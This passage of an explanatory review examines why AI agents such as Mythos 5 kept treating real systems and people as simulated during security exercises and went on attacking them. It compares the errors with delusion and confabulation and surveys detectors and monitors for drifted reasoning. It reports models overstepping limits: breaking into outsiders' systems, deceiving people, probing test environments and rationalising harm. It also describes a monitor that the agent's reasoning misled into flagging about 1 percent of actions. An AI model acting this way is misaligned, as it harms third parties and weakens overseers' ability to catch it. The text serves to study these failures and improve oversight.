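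The September assessment went further and described two problems: biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in favour of an action, and recklessness, which means pursuing the task even when that could cause harm. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". In July, Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured that the most recent of the three models stopped by itself, but the 5.5 percent result makes this much less reassuring.

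The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that all four cases came from one partner's exercises and calls them a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate model failures. A case at OpenAI supports this view. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Irregular found that OpenAI's models, which had internet access by mistake, broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company.

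The configuration error explains how the models got online and why they started with the wrong guess, but not why they kept believing it despite so much evidence. Mythos 5 treated a real developer as simulated even though AISI had deliberately switched on internet access. The September account therefore seems closer to the truth, at least for Mythos 5.

Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check its analysis, and it has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access for an investigation. METR had published no findings on the incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), is based only on an earlier Anthropic document.

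### Biased reasoning in later models

Anthropic then built simulated exercises to test how other models behave. In one, the only solution was outside the permitted scope, and researchers counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In another, the model could not finish the task without probing or breaking the limits of its test environment. For a third test, researchers designed 12 scenarios to provoke biased reasoning and ran each one five times. A model then graded the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10.

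| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempt to leave the test environment | Average bias grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 4.5–4.7 |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 4.5–4.7 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 4.1 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1.6 |

The two newest models did much better than Mythos 5 on every measure. But they took severely harmful actions about as often as the older Opus models, even though their reasoning was graded far less biased. Opus 4.7's reasoning was slightly more biased than Mythos 5's, but it took severely harmful actions about a quarter as often. So biased reasoning explains only part of the harm, and a model's willingness to act on a convenient conclusion must matter too.

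In every harmful run of the first exercise, the model treated at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 usually considered everything simulated, but in 24 percent of its harmful runs it accepted that the infrastructure was real and concluded that the people were bots or actors. The exercise was a simulation, and the software running it tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often such actions would occur in ordinary use.

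Anthropic also looked for a cause in the training process and found no single one. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes, most often as an argument that the tests would not check something, and did not become more common as training went on. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by pointing out that the website or application was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in a subset of tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, and some of those tasks had flaws that made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that it was working in simulations during training. However, a model that has practised mainly in simulations may learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure, and that assumption, though sensible in training, is dangerous afterwards.

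The best evidence of a cause comes from comparing two versions of the model trained from the same midpoint. One received more exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task had a legitimate obstacle, along with similar lessons about limits. Its average bias grade fell from 5.2 to 2.8, while that of the released Mythos 5 fell only to 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of these exercises out of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy, and now calls that a mistake. Anthropic had also started penalising unnecessary clarifying questions, so the missing exercises may not explain the whole difference.

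## How far does the comparison with delusion hold?

"Biased reasoning" is Anthropic's name for what went wrong with Mythos 5, but other descriptions also fit the transcript. The model's expectation of a simulation may have been too strong for the evidence to shift, as in some accounts of delusion. It may have reached whichever conclusion let it carry on with its task. Its written reasoning may not have matched its internal state. Or it may have drawn a sensible conclusion from instructions that were false. More than one of these can be true at once, but they disagree about what should end the mistake:

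| Reading | What should end the mistake |
|---|---|
| Prior too strong for the evidence | Enough evidence from the surroundings |
| Motivated reasoning | An acceptable way to stop, or a different reward |
| Writing that does not match the internal state | A change to the internal state, whatever the text says |
| Reasonable inference from a false instruction | A correct instruction |

### A strong prior and a protected one

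Suppose an agent starts at odds of 99 to 1 that its world is simulated, which leaves the real world a probability of 1 percent. It then makes five independent observations, each three times as likely in the real world. The odds of "real" become

1/99 × 3⁵ = 243/99 ≈ 2.45

| Observations so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "real" | 1% | 3% | 8% | 21% | 45% | 71% |

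The agent began almost certain of something false, and five modest clues were enough to change its mind.

Now suppose that by "simulated" the agent means a perfect replica of the real world. A replica would produce each observation exactly as often as the real world does, so every likelihood ratio is 1. The probability of "real" therefore stays at 1 percent, however many observations the agent makes. This agent also follows Bayes' rule correctly, but it gave the replica too much probability to begin with.

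A more careful agent would divide up its 99 percent confidence that it is in a simulation before observing anything. Suppose it gives 98.9 percent to an ordinary simulation with visible flaws and 0.1 percent to a perfect replica. Each observation is three times as likely in the real world or the replica as in the ordinary simulation. After five observations, the agent gives 66 percent to the real world, 27 percent to the ordinary simulation and 7 percent to the replica. After ten, it gives 91 percent to the real world and 9 percent to the replica. The replica stays ten times less likely than the real world because no observation can distinguish the two. The agent can become sure of the replica only by transferring its confidence in an ordinary simulation to the replica once the ordinary simulation stops fitting the observations. An instruction that an exercise has no internet access supports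 an ordinary simulation, but it is hardly evidence that someone has copied the whole internet.

A strong prior should give way after a predictable number of contrary clues, while a protected hypothesis has no such threshold. In AISI's tests, a few clues that a developer was real were usually enough to correct what Mythos 5 said about an attack, but even many more did not stop it from attacking. A strong prior alone does not explain this difference.

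The strong-prior reading best explains Gemini 3, which refused to accept the date while editing a newsletter, even though disbelieving it didn't help with the editing. It explains Mythos 5 less well. Mythos 5's admissions of possible harm faded as evidence grew that it was on the real internet, but the influence of a fixed prior should have weakened as that evidence grew. Models of delusion have a similar gap, since they also need something to change after the belief forms.

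### Conclusions that serve the task

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025) defines motivated reasoning as working towards a desired outcome by stressing the reasons for it and playing down the reasons against. For a model, the "desired" outcome can simply be the one its training rewarded. If so, changing the reward should change the model's arguments, even if the evidence stays the same.

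They tested this on Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Some questions offered a choice between a safe option with a middling result and a gamble that might turn out better or worse. They rewarded one copy for recommending the safe option and another for recommending the gamble, then gave each copy written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, both copies followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to justify what they had learned to recommend. Both copies answered the same kind of question, so the evidence in the questions cannot explain why they argued in opposite directions.

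A larger model graded the reasoning, and one of the researchers rated 50 answers from another task as a check. Their scores were within one point on a five-point scale in 46 cases. A bigger concern is that the main prompt asked the model to name the correct answer before going through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterward. Without that request, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly.

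The security incidents fit this reading, though this is easy to miss from Mythos 5 alone. The models held different false beliefs, but each belief made it seem acceptable to continue. According to Anthropic, the early version of Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but 87 percent of its reasoning passages treated its targets as part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was real but assumed it had permission. The internal research model also gave up readily when it had an approved way to do so, and extra training that rewarded accepting failure made a version of Mythos 5 less biased.

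Some results fit this reading less well. Among the episodes of Mythos 5's training that Anthropic flagged as biased, 18.6 percent involved an invented excuse for giving up, so the convenient conclusion is not always the one that finishes the task. Biased reasoning also did not become more common during training, which it should have if the rewards were steadily teaching it. And this reading can be defended against contrary evidence as easily as the replica hypothesis, because almost any conclusion a model reaches can look convenient afterwards. Howe and Carroll avoided that problem by fixing the reward in advance, but nobody did so in the incidents.

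### Writing and internal state

Motivated reasoning need not be hidden, since, as Howe and Carroll point out, a chain of thought can faithfully record a biased process. The mismatch reading is a stronger claim because it requires that something inside the model represented the internet as real while the model described it as simulated in its text.

Models can leave the cause of an answer out of their reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, gave three small models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured option A. For cases where the reasoning never mentioned the hint, they used a probe (a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity) to predict, before the model had written anything, whether the hint would change its answer. The probe's scores ranged from 65 to 82 percent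 on a measure where guessing gets 50. In one test on Qwen3-8B, a probe identified the hinted option with 99 percent accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to the chance level of 25 percent in the middle, and 95 percent at the end. The model seems to have returned to the hint as it approached its answer.

But a hint that sways an answer is different from a true belief that contradicts the text. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, come closer to the question by comparing two ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning, one from its internal activity and one from the text so far. They measured how differently the two improved as the reasoning went on, with zero meaning that they improved together:

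| Model | General-knowledge questions | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On the easier questions, the models had often settled on an answer long before the text showed it. On the hard ones, DeepSeek-R1's text tracked its internal state, and gpt-oss-120b's did so less closely. Sudden realisations and changes of direction in the text appeared almost only in responses where internal confidence also shifted a lot. So the text is most likely to differ from the internal state when a model has little left to work out. It is unknown whether that describes a model hundreds of actions into a security exercise.

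Anthropic's direct evidence is thin. One of its tools found traces of words like "probably" at 11.6 percent of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in comparable text. A second tool, which turns internal activity into sentences, consistently described rationalisation in 103 of 2,430 answers where the model had said its actions were harmless. Anthropic notes that a phrase like "building a justification" in its output may only describe what the model was openly writing.

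The best evidence against this reading comes from editing the model's written reasoning. When Anthropic began the internal research model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real, the model backed off every time. It backed off 14 percent of the time with a neutral opening, and never when the opening said the internet was simulated. If the written reasoning had only been a cover for a decision made elsewhere, changing it should have had much less effect. The question is more open for Mythos 5, because signs that the internet was real changed what it wrote but not what it did.

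### False instructions

The most charitable reading is that the models believed what they read. Their prompts stated that they had no internet access, and Anthropic said in July that such exercises commonly include realistic details. A model should therefore expect a good exercise to include a convincing website.

This explanation accounts for how the runs began, but it also implies that a correct instruction will fix the problem. But when Mythos 5 was reminded of the permitted scope, the reminder lost much of its effect within a few turns. The model also treated a real developer as simulated in AISI's exercise, where it had been given internet access deliberately. Gemini 3 fits the explanation even less well, because it rejected the correct date given in its instructions.

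The separate copies of Mythos 5 that judged most of the evidence to be real had not read the statement about internet access. In a further experiment, researchers could give new copies that statement, but none of the history of the run, and ask again. If these copies called most of the evidence simulated, the false instruction would explain much of the error. If they still called it real, the cause would have to be something in the run itself. Until someone runs this experiment, the most likely explanation of the Mythos 5 case is that a false instruction led to the model's first guess and pressure to continue kept the model from changing it.

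### How a model differs from a patient

People's senses keep supplying information whether they ask for it or not. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, adds that people can check one sense against another, whereas language models rely on patterns in text. Luthra (2026), in *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, argues that models lack the brain's built-in feedback between what it predicts and what it senses. This difference matters most when a model answers from memory. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and could read the results, so it had plenty of input. But an agent sees mainly what its own actions bring back, so a bad plan also affects which evidence it gets.

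Precision, the weight that the brain is thought to give each signal, has no known counterpart in a language model. The usual candidate is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses its next word. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026) compare temperature to dopamine, which may regulate precision in the brain, but they call the analogy functional rather than mechanistic. Temperature is a single number that makes all of a model's word choices more or less varied, so it cannot make the model give a security certificate more weight than a date.

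A model's false belief can also disappear when its context does, whereas a delusion can last for years. Mythos 5's belief survived conflicting evidence, but a fresh copy did not share it, and even replacing the context with a summary could weaken it. Gemini 3's trouble with the date is more like a fixed belief in this respect, because it came from training and could return in any new conversation.

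The last difference is that developers reward models for finishing tasks. The nearest human equivalent may be the relief that a delusion brings after a period of confusion. But a developer can change the reward and retrain the model. Anthropic's comparison of two versions of Mythos 5 came close to the kind of causal test Lincoln and colleagues could not find for delusions, although the versions differed in more than one way.

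### Confabulation and dementia

Confabulation is another clinical term applied to AI errors. In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argued that "hallucination" wrongly implies that a model perceives something, and they preferred "confabulation". A person who confabulates produces false details without recognising that they are false, typically because of damage to memory.

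The term "confabulation" suits a model that invents an author's name or a reference. De Boer and colleagues describe several conditions that lead both people and models to make such errors, including missing information and leading questions. For example, when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, both may answer "two", though the story is about Noah. The researchers add that people who confabulate often lose track of where a memory came from, and that models have no robust way to track the sources of what they write. This is close to mistaking one's own guess for a report. Although the behaviour is similar, a model has no memories of past events to lose, and de Boer and colleagues say the underlying mechanisms are fundamentally different.

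Confabulation fills in missing information, so supplying that information ought to help. Mythos 5 already had the information and explained it away, which is more like a delusion. Confabulation is therefore a good description of how drift often starts, but it doesn't explain well why drift continues.

In an article published in April 2026, Minoru Matsui compares language models to dementia with Lewy bodies, a brain disease that often causes visual hallucinations and marked swings in alertness. Discourse Depot's *Metaphor Audit* (2026) examines the article, and the website's longer analysis, *Large Language Models as Inadvertent Models of Dementia with Lewy Bodies* (2026), quotes it directly. The website uses a language model to criticise how people write about AI, so its judgments need some caution. Matsui argues that the resemblance is strictly structural. In this view, language models generate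 fluent text without the operations needed to treat truth as a constraint, and the resulting errors are "breakdowns in reality endorsement rather than failures of perception or reasoning".

The distinction between recognising something and endorsing it is useful, because Mythos 5 could recognise real systems when it saw only the evidence, but did not treat them as real during its run. Matsui also writes that models do not track whether a claim conflicts with an existing record. This is too strong, because reasoning models often notice and fix wrong steps in their own work. The comparison with the disease also adds little to the explanation of a model's swings, since a change in its context can already account for them.

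The weakest comparison comes from a study in the Christmas issue of the *BMJ*, in which doctors gave chatbots a screening test for dementia. Scimex's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of early dementia* reports that GPT-4o scored 26 out of 30, just inside the normal range, while GPT-4 and Claude scored 25 and Gemini 1.0 scored 16. The chatbots did worst on the visual and empathy tests. According to BMJ Group's *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, older versions tended to do worse, "like older patients". But doctors worry about a low score because it suggests that the patient used to do better. Gemini 1.0 had not declined, and its successors did better because Google had improved them.

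### The objection that it is all statistics

Some critics reject every comparison of this kind. Discourse Depot argues that a language model calculates which words are likely to come next, and has no perceptions, beliefs or contact with reality to lose. Clinical language makes the software sound more like a mind than it is. It also obscures the responsibility of the companies that choose how to build and release these products, because nobody chooses an illness.

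The point about responsibility is a good one, because "the model was deluded" is a much more comfortable explanation for a company than "we left the network connected and dropped the training exercises that might have helped". Even Anthropic's phrase "biased reasoning" places the fault in the model, although its report does discuss both decisions.

The claim about statistics proves less. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model human decisions as pattern completion too, with people acting largely as if they were answering the question "What does someone like me do in a situation like this?" They assume, but do not prove, that the brain contains something like a language model. But if the theory is even coherent, calling a process pattern completion does not settle whether it can also involve something like belief.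 The statistical description is also too general to be much use by itself, because it is equally true of a model that stops its attack and of one that continues.

Discourse Depot's *Deconstruct* (2026) offers a better way to sort the claims, which is to rewrite them in purely mechanical language and see how much meaning is left. "The model has a strong prior" becomes "this context increases the amount of evidence needed to change the model's answer", which could be measured. Smith and colleagues propose that language models resemble the brain's left hemisphere, and that human overseers supply what the right hemisphere would. Much less of this proposal is left after the same rewriting, only the advice to have a person check the output, which was already good advice without the comparison.

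### Predictions and labels

The most useful idea from the study of delusions is the distinction between a belief that more evidence could correct and one whose holder can explain away any evidence. This distinction suggests an experiment that nobody has reported. Researchers could tell a model at the start of an exercise that no replica of the internet exists, then let it find ordinary signs of the real one. If the replica hypothesis had been protecting the belief, those signs should begin to change the model's actions as well as its words. If the model carried on regardless, or switched to a new excuse such as an imaginary permission, motivated reasoning would seem more likely.

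Other parts of the comparison lead to similar tests. Researchers could vary how strongly the instructions suggest a simulation and count the clues needed to overcome that suggestion. They could also vary the reward for stopping while keeping the evidence the same. If models lose track of where their claims came from, labeling a model's guess as a guess should make the model trust it less.

Dementia scores, brain hemispheres and the likeness between temperature and dopamine are only labels at present, because they don't identify which change to a model would reduce its errors. "Delusional" is also a label when it means only that a model was wrong and persisted in the error. Precision may prove to be just a label too, but it would become a real explanation if someone measured how much each kind of evidence changes a model's stated probabilities and found that the same evidence changed them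 less once the model had committed to a plan.

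## What signals show that reasoning has lost touch with the facts?

Reasoning that has drifted from the facts is hard to spot by reading it, because each step fits the ones before it. Researchers have therefore built detectors that score each answer or step by how likely it is to be wrong. They usually evaluate a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

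### Agreement across repeated answers

One common method asks a model the same question several times, on the assumption that a model that is guessing will give different answers. Wording complicates this, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with the problem by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a language model judges. In its simplest form, semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

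semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here p is the share of answers in a group, and the sum runs over all the groups. One of the paper's examples asks what the drug sotorasib targets. The model sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. Suppose that out of ten answers, six say G12C, three say G12D and one names something else:

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

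Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with different meanings would score 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for a method that asks the model whether its answer is true. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are now old. Semantic entropy also raised false alarms when it grouped answers too finely. For example, a model asked when a television service launched sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year, and semantic entropy treated this difference as uncertainty.

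A more serious problem is that ten wrong answers of G12D would score 0, the same as ten right answers. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, and they write that it "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad".

### Errors that never vary

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these repeated mistakes, which they call self-consistent errors. An error counts as self-consistent if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 more answers, drawn with some randomness, all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking whether a model's answers agree can therefore catch a smaller share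 of its mistakes as models improve.

They then compared four types of detector on both kinds of error. The table shows the AUROC averaged over four models and two sets of questions. The last row adds evidence from a second model.

| Detector | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.79 | 0.66 |
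| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe on the model's internal activity | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The semantic entropy result follows almost automatically from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected errors that do not vary, and right answers sometimes vary a little, so right answers can look more suspicious. The other three results are more informative because those detectors do not compare answers with one another and still did much worse.

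*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) instead kept only answers to which the model gave a probability of at least 95 percent. Agreement between repeated samples was again almost useless, with AUROCs of 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen-8B. The spread of probability over other possible tokens did better, at 0.69 and 0.73. Token probabilities may therefore show uncertainty that repeated sampling misses, even when the model gives its answer a high probability.

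Agreement can also have a cause unrelated to the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for everyone who ran the test in 28 percent of the cases drawn from GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. A smaller version of the model tended to avoid option D regardless of its content, and its accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled the options. A few questions may also have had incorrect answer keys.

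### Evidence from a second model

To get the gain in the last row of the table, Tan and colleagues gave a second model the question and the first model's answer. They trained a probe on the second model's internal activity and combined its score with the original probe's. This helped because different models often make different mistakes. Llama 3.1-70B made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Even second models with 3 billion parameters helped slightly, but a larger model from another family helped most.

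Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that a model reading another model's text could locate the start of a hallucination at least as well as the model that wrote the text, sometimes even when the reader was smaller. A second model is closer to one of Lewis's independent witnesses than another sample from the first model is. But both models may share a common misconception, and the second model's knowledge is limited. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes research in which models judging answers without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions the models could answer correctly themselves.

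### Why agreement misleads most when reasoning drifts

Tan and colleagues suspect that many self-consistent errors come from training, for example from misconceptions in a model's training text. Drift can also produce self-consistent errors, even when the model has learned the right fact. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes cases where a model's earlier reasoning leads it to generate a false statement despite that knowledge.

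Suppose a model adopts a false framing in seven out of ten fresh attempts at a problem. The semantic entropy of those ten answers would be about 0.61, which might prompt a closer look. But if a detector samples ten new answers from a point after the model has adopted the framing, all ten may repeat it, which would give an entropy of 0. Those answers share one context, so their agreement is not independent evidence that the framing is correct.

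During the Mythos 5 run, the share of the model's answers to Anthropic's questions that admitted possible harm fell from about 60 percent to 15 percent and then almost to zero. If the answers are grouped by whether they admit possible harm, their semantic entropy would have fallen from about 0.67 to 0.42 and then close to zero. A detector based on agreement would therefore have given weaker warnings as the evidence against the model's conclusion accumulated.

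Separate attempts that each start afresh don't share a context, but reasoning can still lead them to the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, collected eight answers to each of 1,171 problems from two Qwen3 models, with thinking switched on and off. In all ten comparisons, thinking raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match, typically by about 13 percentage points. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, that chance rose from 30 to 49 percent. The pattern held when Althoubi looked only at problems that the model often got wrong in both modes.

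Thinking also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average, so majority voting remained about as useful overall. The remaining errors are dangerous because they are more likely to match each other.

### Stated confidence and internal activity

A detector can also ask the model how sure it is. This assumes that the model can judge its own reliability and will report that judgment. Mythos 5 gives reason to doubt this, since it lowered its estimate of how likely its target was to be real merely because someone asked why it was going ahead. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) warns that a model's written judgments can be unreliable after reinforcement learning, and instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to each permitted answer.

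Token probabilities can mislead too. Althoubi found that in Qwen3-8B, a high probability for an answer's tokens signaled a right answer when thinking was off and a wrong one when it was on. A threshold set in one mode would therefore favor wrong answers in the other. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight in a vote. Across 280 combinations of method, model and problem set, none reliably beat a plain majority vote.

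Probes use a model's internal activity rather than its statements about itself. They rely on right and wrong answers producing different activity, and the table above suggests that they often do. But probes are trained on labelled examples and may learn patterns specific to those examples. On self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues' probes averaged 0.81 when trained and tested on the same set of questions, compared with the 0.75 in the table for probes trained on one set and tested on the other. An agent in an unfamiliar situation is likely to be a harder test than this change from trivia to science questions.

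### How much an answer depends on the evidence

A more direct approach is to remove the evidence and see whether the answer changes. Bhatt (2026), in *Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, calls this measure context uptake. In practice, it compares the probability of the model's answer with and without the supplied document:

uptake ≈ ln P(answer | question, document) − ln P(answer | question)

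Suppose a document states that a meeting has moved to Thursday. If a model gives "Thursday" a probability of 0.9 with the document and 0.1 without it, the uptake is ln 9, or about 2.2. If the model instead answers "Tuesday", and gives that answer a probability of 0.6 with the document and 0.5 without it, the uptake is only about 0.18, which suggests that the answer came mostly from the model's prior expectations. Hunter's conclusion at Honda Point would have had an uptake close to zero, because he would have placed his ship south of the station with or without the radio.

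Bhatt tested the idea on 200 examples from HaluBench, a collection of questions, documents and answers. Half of the answers were hallucinated. A score that combined uptake with checks on how well claims survived rewording had an AUROC of 0.80. The best version, which learned from labelled examples and gave extra weight to names and numbers, reached 0.87. These results do not show how well uptake works by itself, and the scores may be too high because the sample was so small.

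Bhatt also had the model explain several times why a claim was true, and measured how similar the explanations were. The similarity did not help separate hallucinations from facts. The explanations probably agreed because they all started from the same claim.

Uptake comes closer than the other signals to measuring grounding, but it can mislead. A correct answer that the model already knew will have low uptake and may cause a false alarm. An answer will have high uptake if it faithfully repeats false evidence, such as the Mythos 5 prompt's statement that there was no internet access. If the supplied text includes the model's own earlier guess, high uptake may only mean that the model relied on that guess. To measure grounding, a detector would have to remove the outside evidence while keeping the model's conclusions, or change a fact in the evidence and check whether the answer changes to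 match.

A check for this problem would have to look at what a model does as well as what it writes. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5's writing often took account of signs that it was on the real internet, but its actions almost never did.

### Signals that build up along a chain

The methods so far mostly judge a finished answer. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) points out that most detectors reduce a whole chain of thought to one score, which does not show where the first error occurred. An agent's developers need to locate that error before the agent acts on it.

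Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, built a detector that monitors a model's chain of thought as the model writes it. They collected more than 10,000 chains from three small models, and Claude labelled each sentence for whether it introduced an error and whether the reasoning up to that point had gone wrong. These labels can differ because a sentence may follow correctly from an earlier mistake, and one error doesn't always make the rest of the reasoning wrong. One probe learned to predict the first label from the model's internal activity, and a second used that prediction and the same activity to predict the second label.

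| Model | New error in this sentence | Reasoning so far has gone wrong | Verdict on the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

These AUROCs are good, but the detector was weakest early in the reasoning, when a warning would have been most useful. On Llama's chains, it caught only about a third of new errors in the first third of the reasoning, compared with over 80 percent in the last third. At every stage, about three quarters of its alarms were correct. In the published examples, the warning signal rose quickly after an error but faded only after several correct sentences, so it could continue after the model had corrected itself.

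The labels may also have made the task easier than it would be in real use. Claude had information on whether the final answer was right when it labelled the steps, and the researchers discarded some chains with logically inconsistent labels, such as those in which long-standing errors disappeared without a correct step.

A chain detector's score may also depend on the final answer instead of the reasoning. Zollicoffer and Vu (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, propose two tests for this. One replaces the final answer with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged, and the other removes the steps that announce the answer. If the score depends on the reasoning, neither change should affect it much. Zollicoffer and Vu found that simple features of the text, such as changes in how often the model hedges and how long its steps are, still worked well under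 these tests and were competitive with more complex detectors.

The Martingale Score also concerns how reasoning develops, but it requires many cases and cannot show whether a single chain has drifted. Outsiders cannot see the full chain for many commercial models. As Yu and colleagues note, a provider may show only a summary of the reasoning, which cannot establish what happened in the steps it omits.

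### What a monitor should read

A monitor is usually another language model that reads an agent's transcript and flags harmful behaviour. Anthropic tested one of its monitors, based on Opus 4.8, on three of the incident transcripts. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions and would probably have missed the incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

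Howe and Carroll had seen the same effect in a small monitor, which correctly flagged some answers when given only the answers but approved them when also given the reasoning. A larger monitor was rarely misled in their tests. But Opus 4.8 is far stronger than either of their monitors, so using a stronger monitor is not a complete solution.

A detector should therefore examine the raw evidence without the model's interpretation. Separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the evidence as real when they read it in isolation, and the monitor also did better without the model's commentary. If a monitor reads only the agent's account of a security certificate, it can check whether the account makes sense, but not whether the agent has misread the certificate.

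But removing the reasoning can sometimes make a monitor less effective. In the run by Anthropic's internal research model, the monitor flagged the incident only because the model eventually wrote about the harm it had caused. The actions and results alone did not trigger a flag, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary security exercise. A developer could run a monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any case that either version flags. A large gap between the two verdicts would also be worth investigating, since it would mean the outcome depended on the agent's own account.

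### False alarms

Extra checks are useful only if people can keep up with the alarms. AUROC does not show how many alarms to expect, because that depends on where the developer sets the threshold and how common errors are. At its best threshold, Bhatt's combined score caught 75 percent of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 18 percent of correct answers. In a test where half the answers are hallucinated, about 81 percent of the alarms would be right. If only 50 of 1,000 answers were hallucinated, the detector would catch about 38 and flag 171 correct answers, so only 18 percent of its alarms would be right.

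Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers have the same problem. They detect hacking, which was the assigned task, but cannot detect whether the model has mistaken a real company for a simulated one. They would have blocked all three runs, but each flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic does not use them in security exercises because they flag so much.

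| Signal | What it can detect | What it misses | Known false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across answers | Guesses that vary | Self-consistent errors and shared false framings | Harmless differences, such as a date and a year |
| Stated confidence | Doubt that the model reports | Confident errors | No general rate; answers depend on how the question is put |
| Probe on internal activity | Some self-consistent errors | More errors when the subject is new | Depend on the threshold and the training examples |
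| Second model | Errors that the two models do not share | Shared misconceptions | Depend on the threshold and the second model |
| Context uptake | Answers that ignore the evidence | Faithful use of false evidence | 18% of correct answers in one small test of a combined score |
| Streaming probe | Most errors late in a chain | About two thirds of early errors | About a quarter of alarms; some continue after a correction |
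| Monitor that reads the reasoning | Harm that the model acknowledges | Harm that the reasoning explains away | Unknown from Anthropic's test, which used only harmful runs |
| Monitor that reads only actions and results | Harm visible in the record | Harm that looks like the assigned task | Unknown, for the same reason |

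## Can a model check itself, or does it need outside evidence?

A detector can warn that reasoning may have gone wrong, but someone still has to find and correct the mistake. The easiest approach is to ask the model to check its own work. This can succeed when the context already contains what the model needs, as with a multiplication error. If a fact is missing, or the model has misread one, it may only repeat its mistake when it checks.

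### Asking a model to correct itself

In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that the models of that time could not reliably correct their reasoning without outside feedback. When told to review their answers, the models often replaced right ones with wrong ones. Some earlier experiments seemed more successful, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

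A little algebra shows why that help matters so much. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − b) + (1 − a) × f

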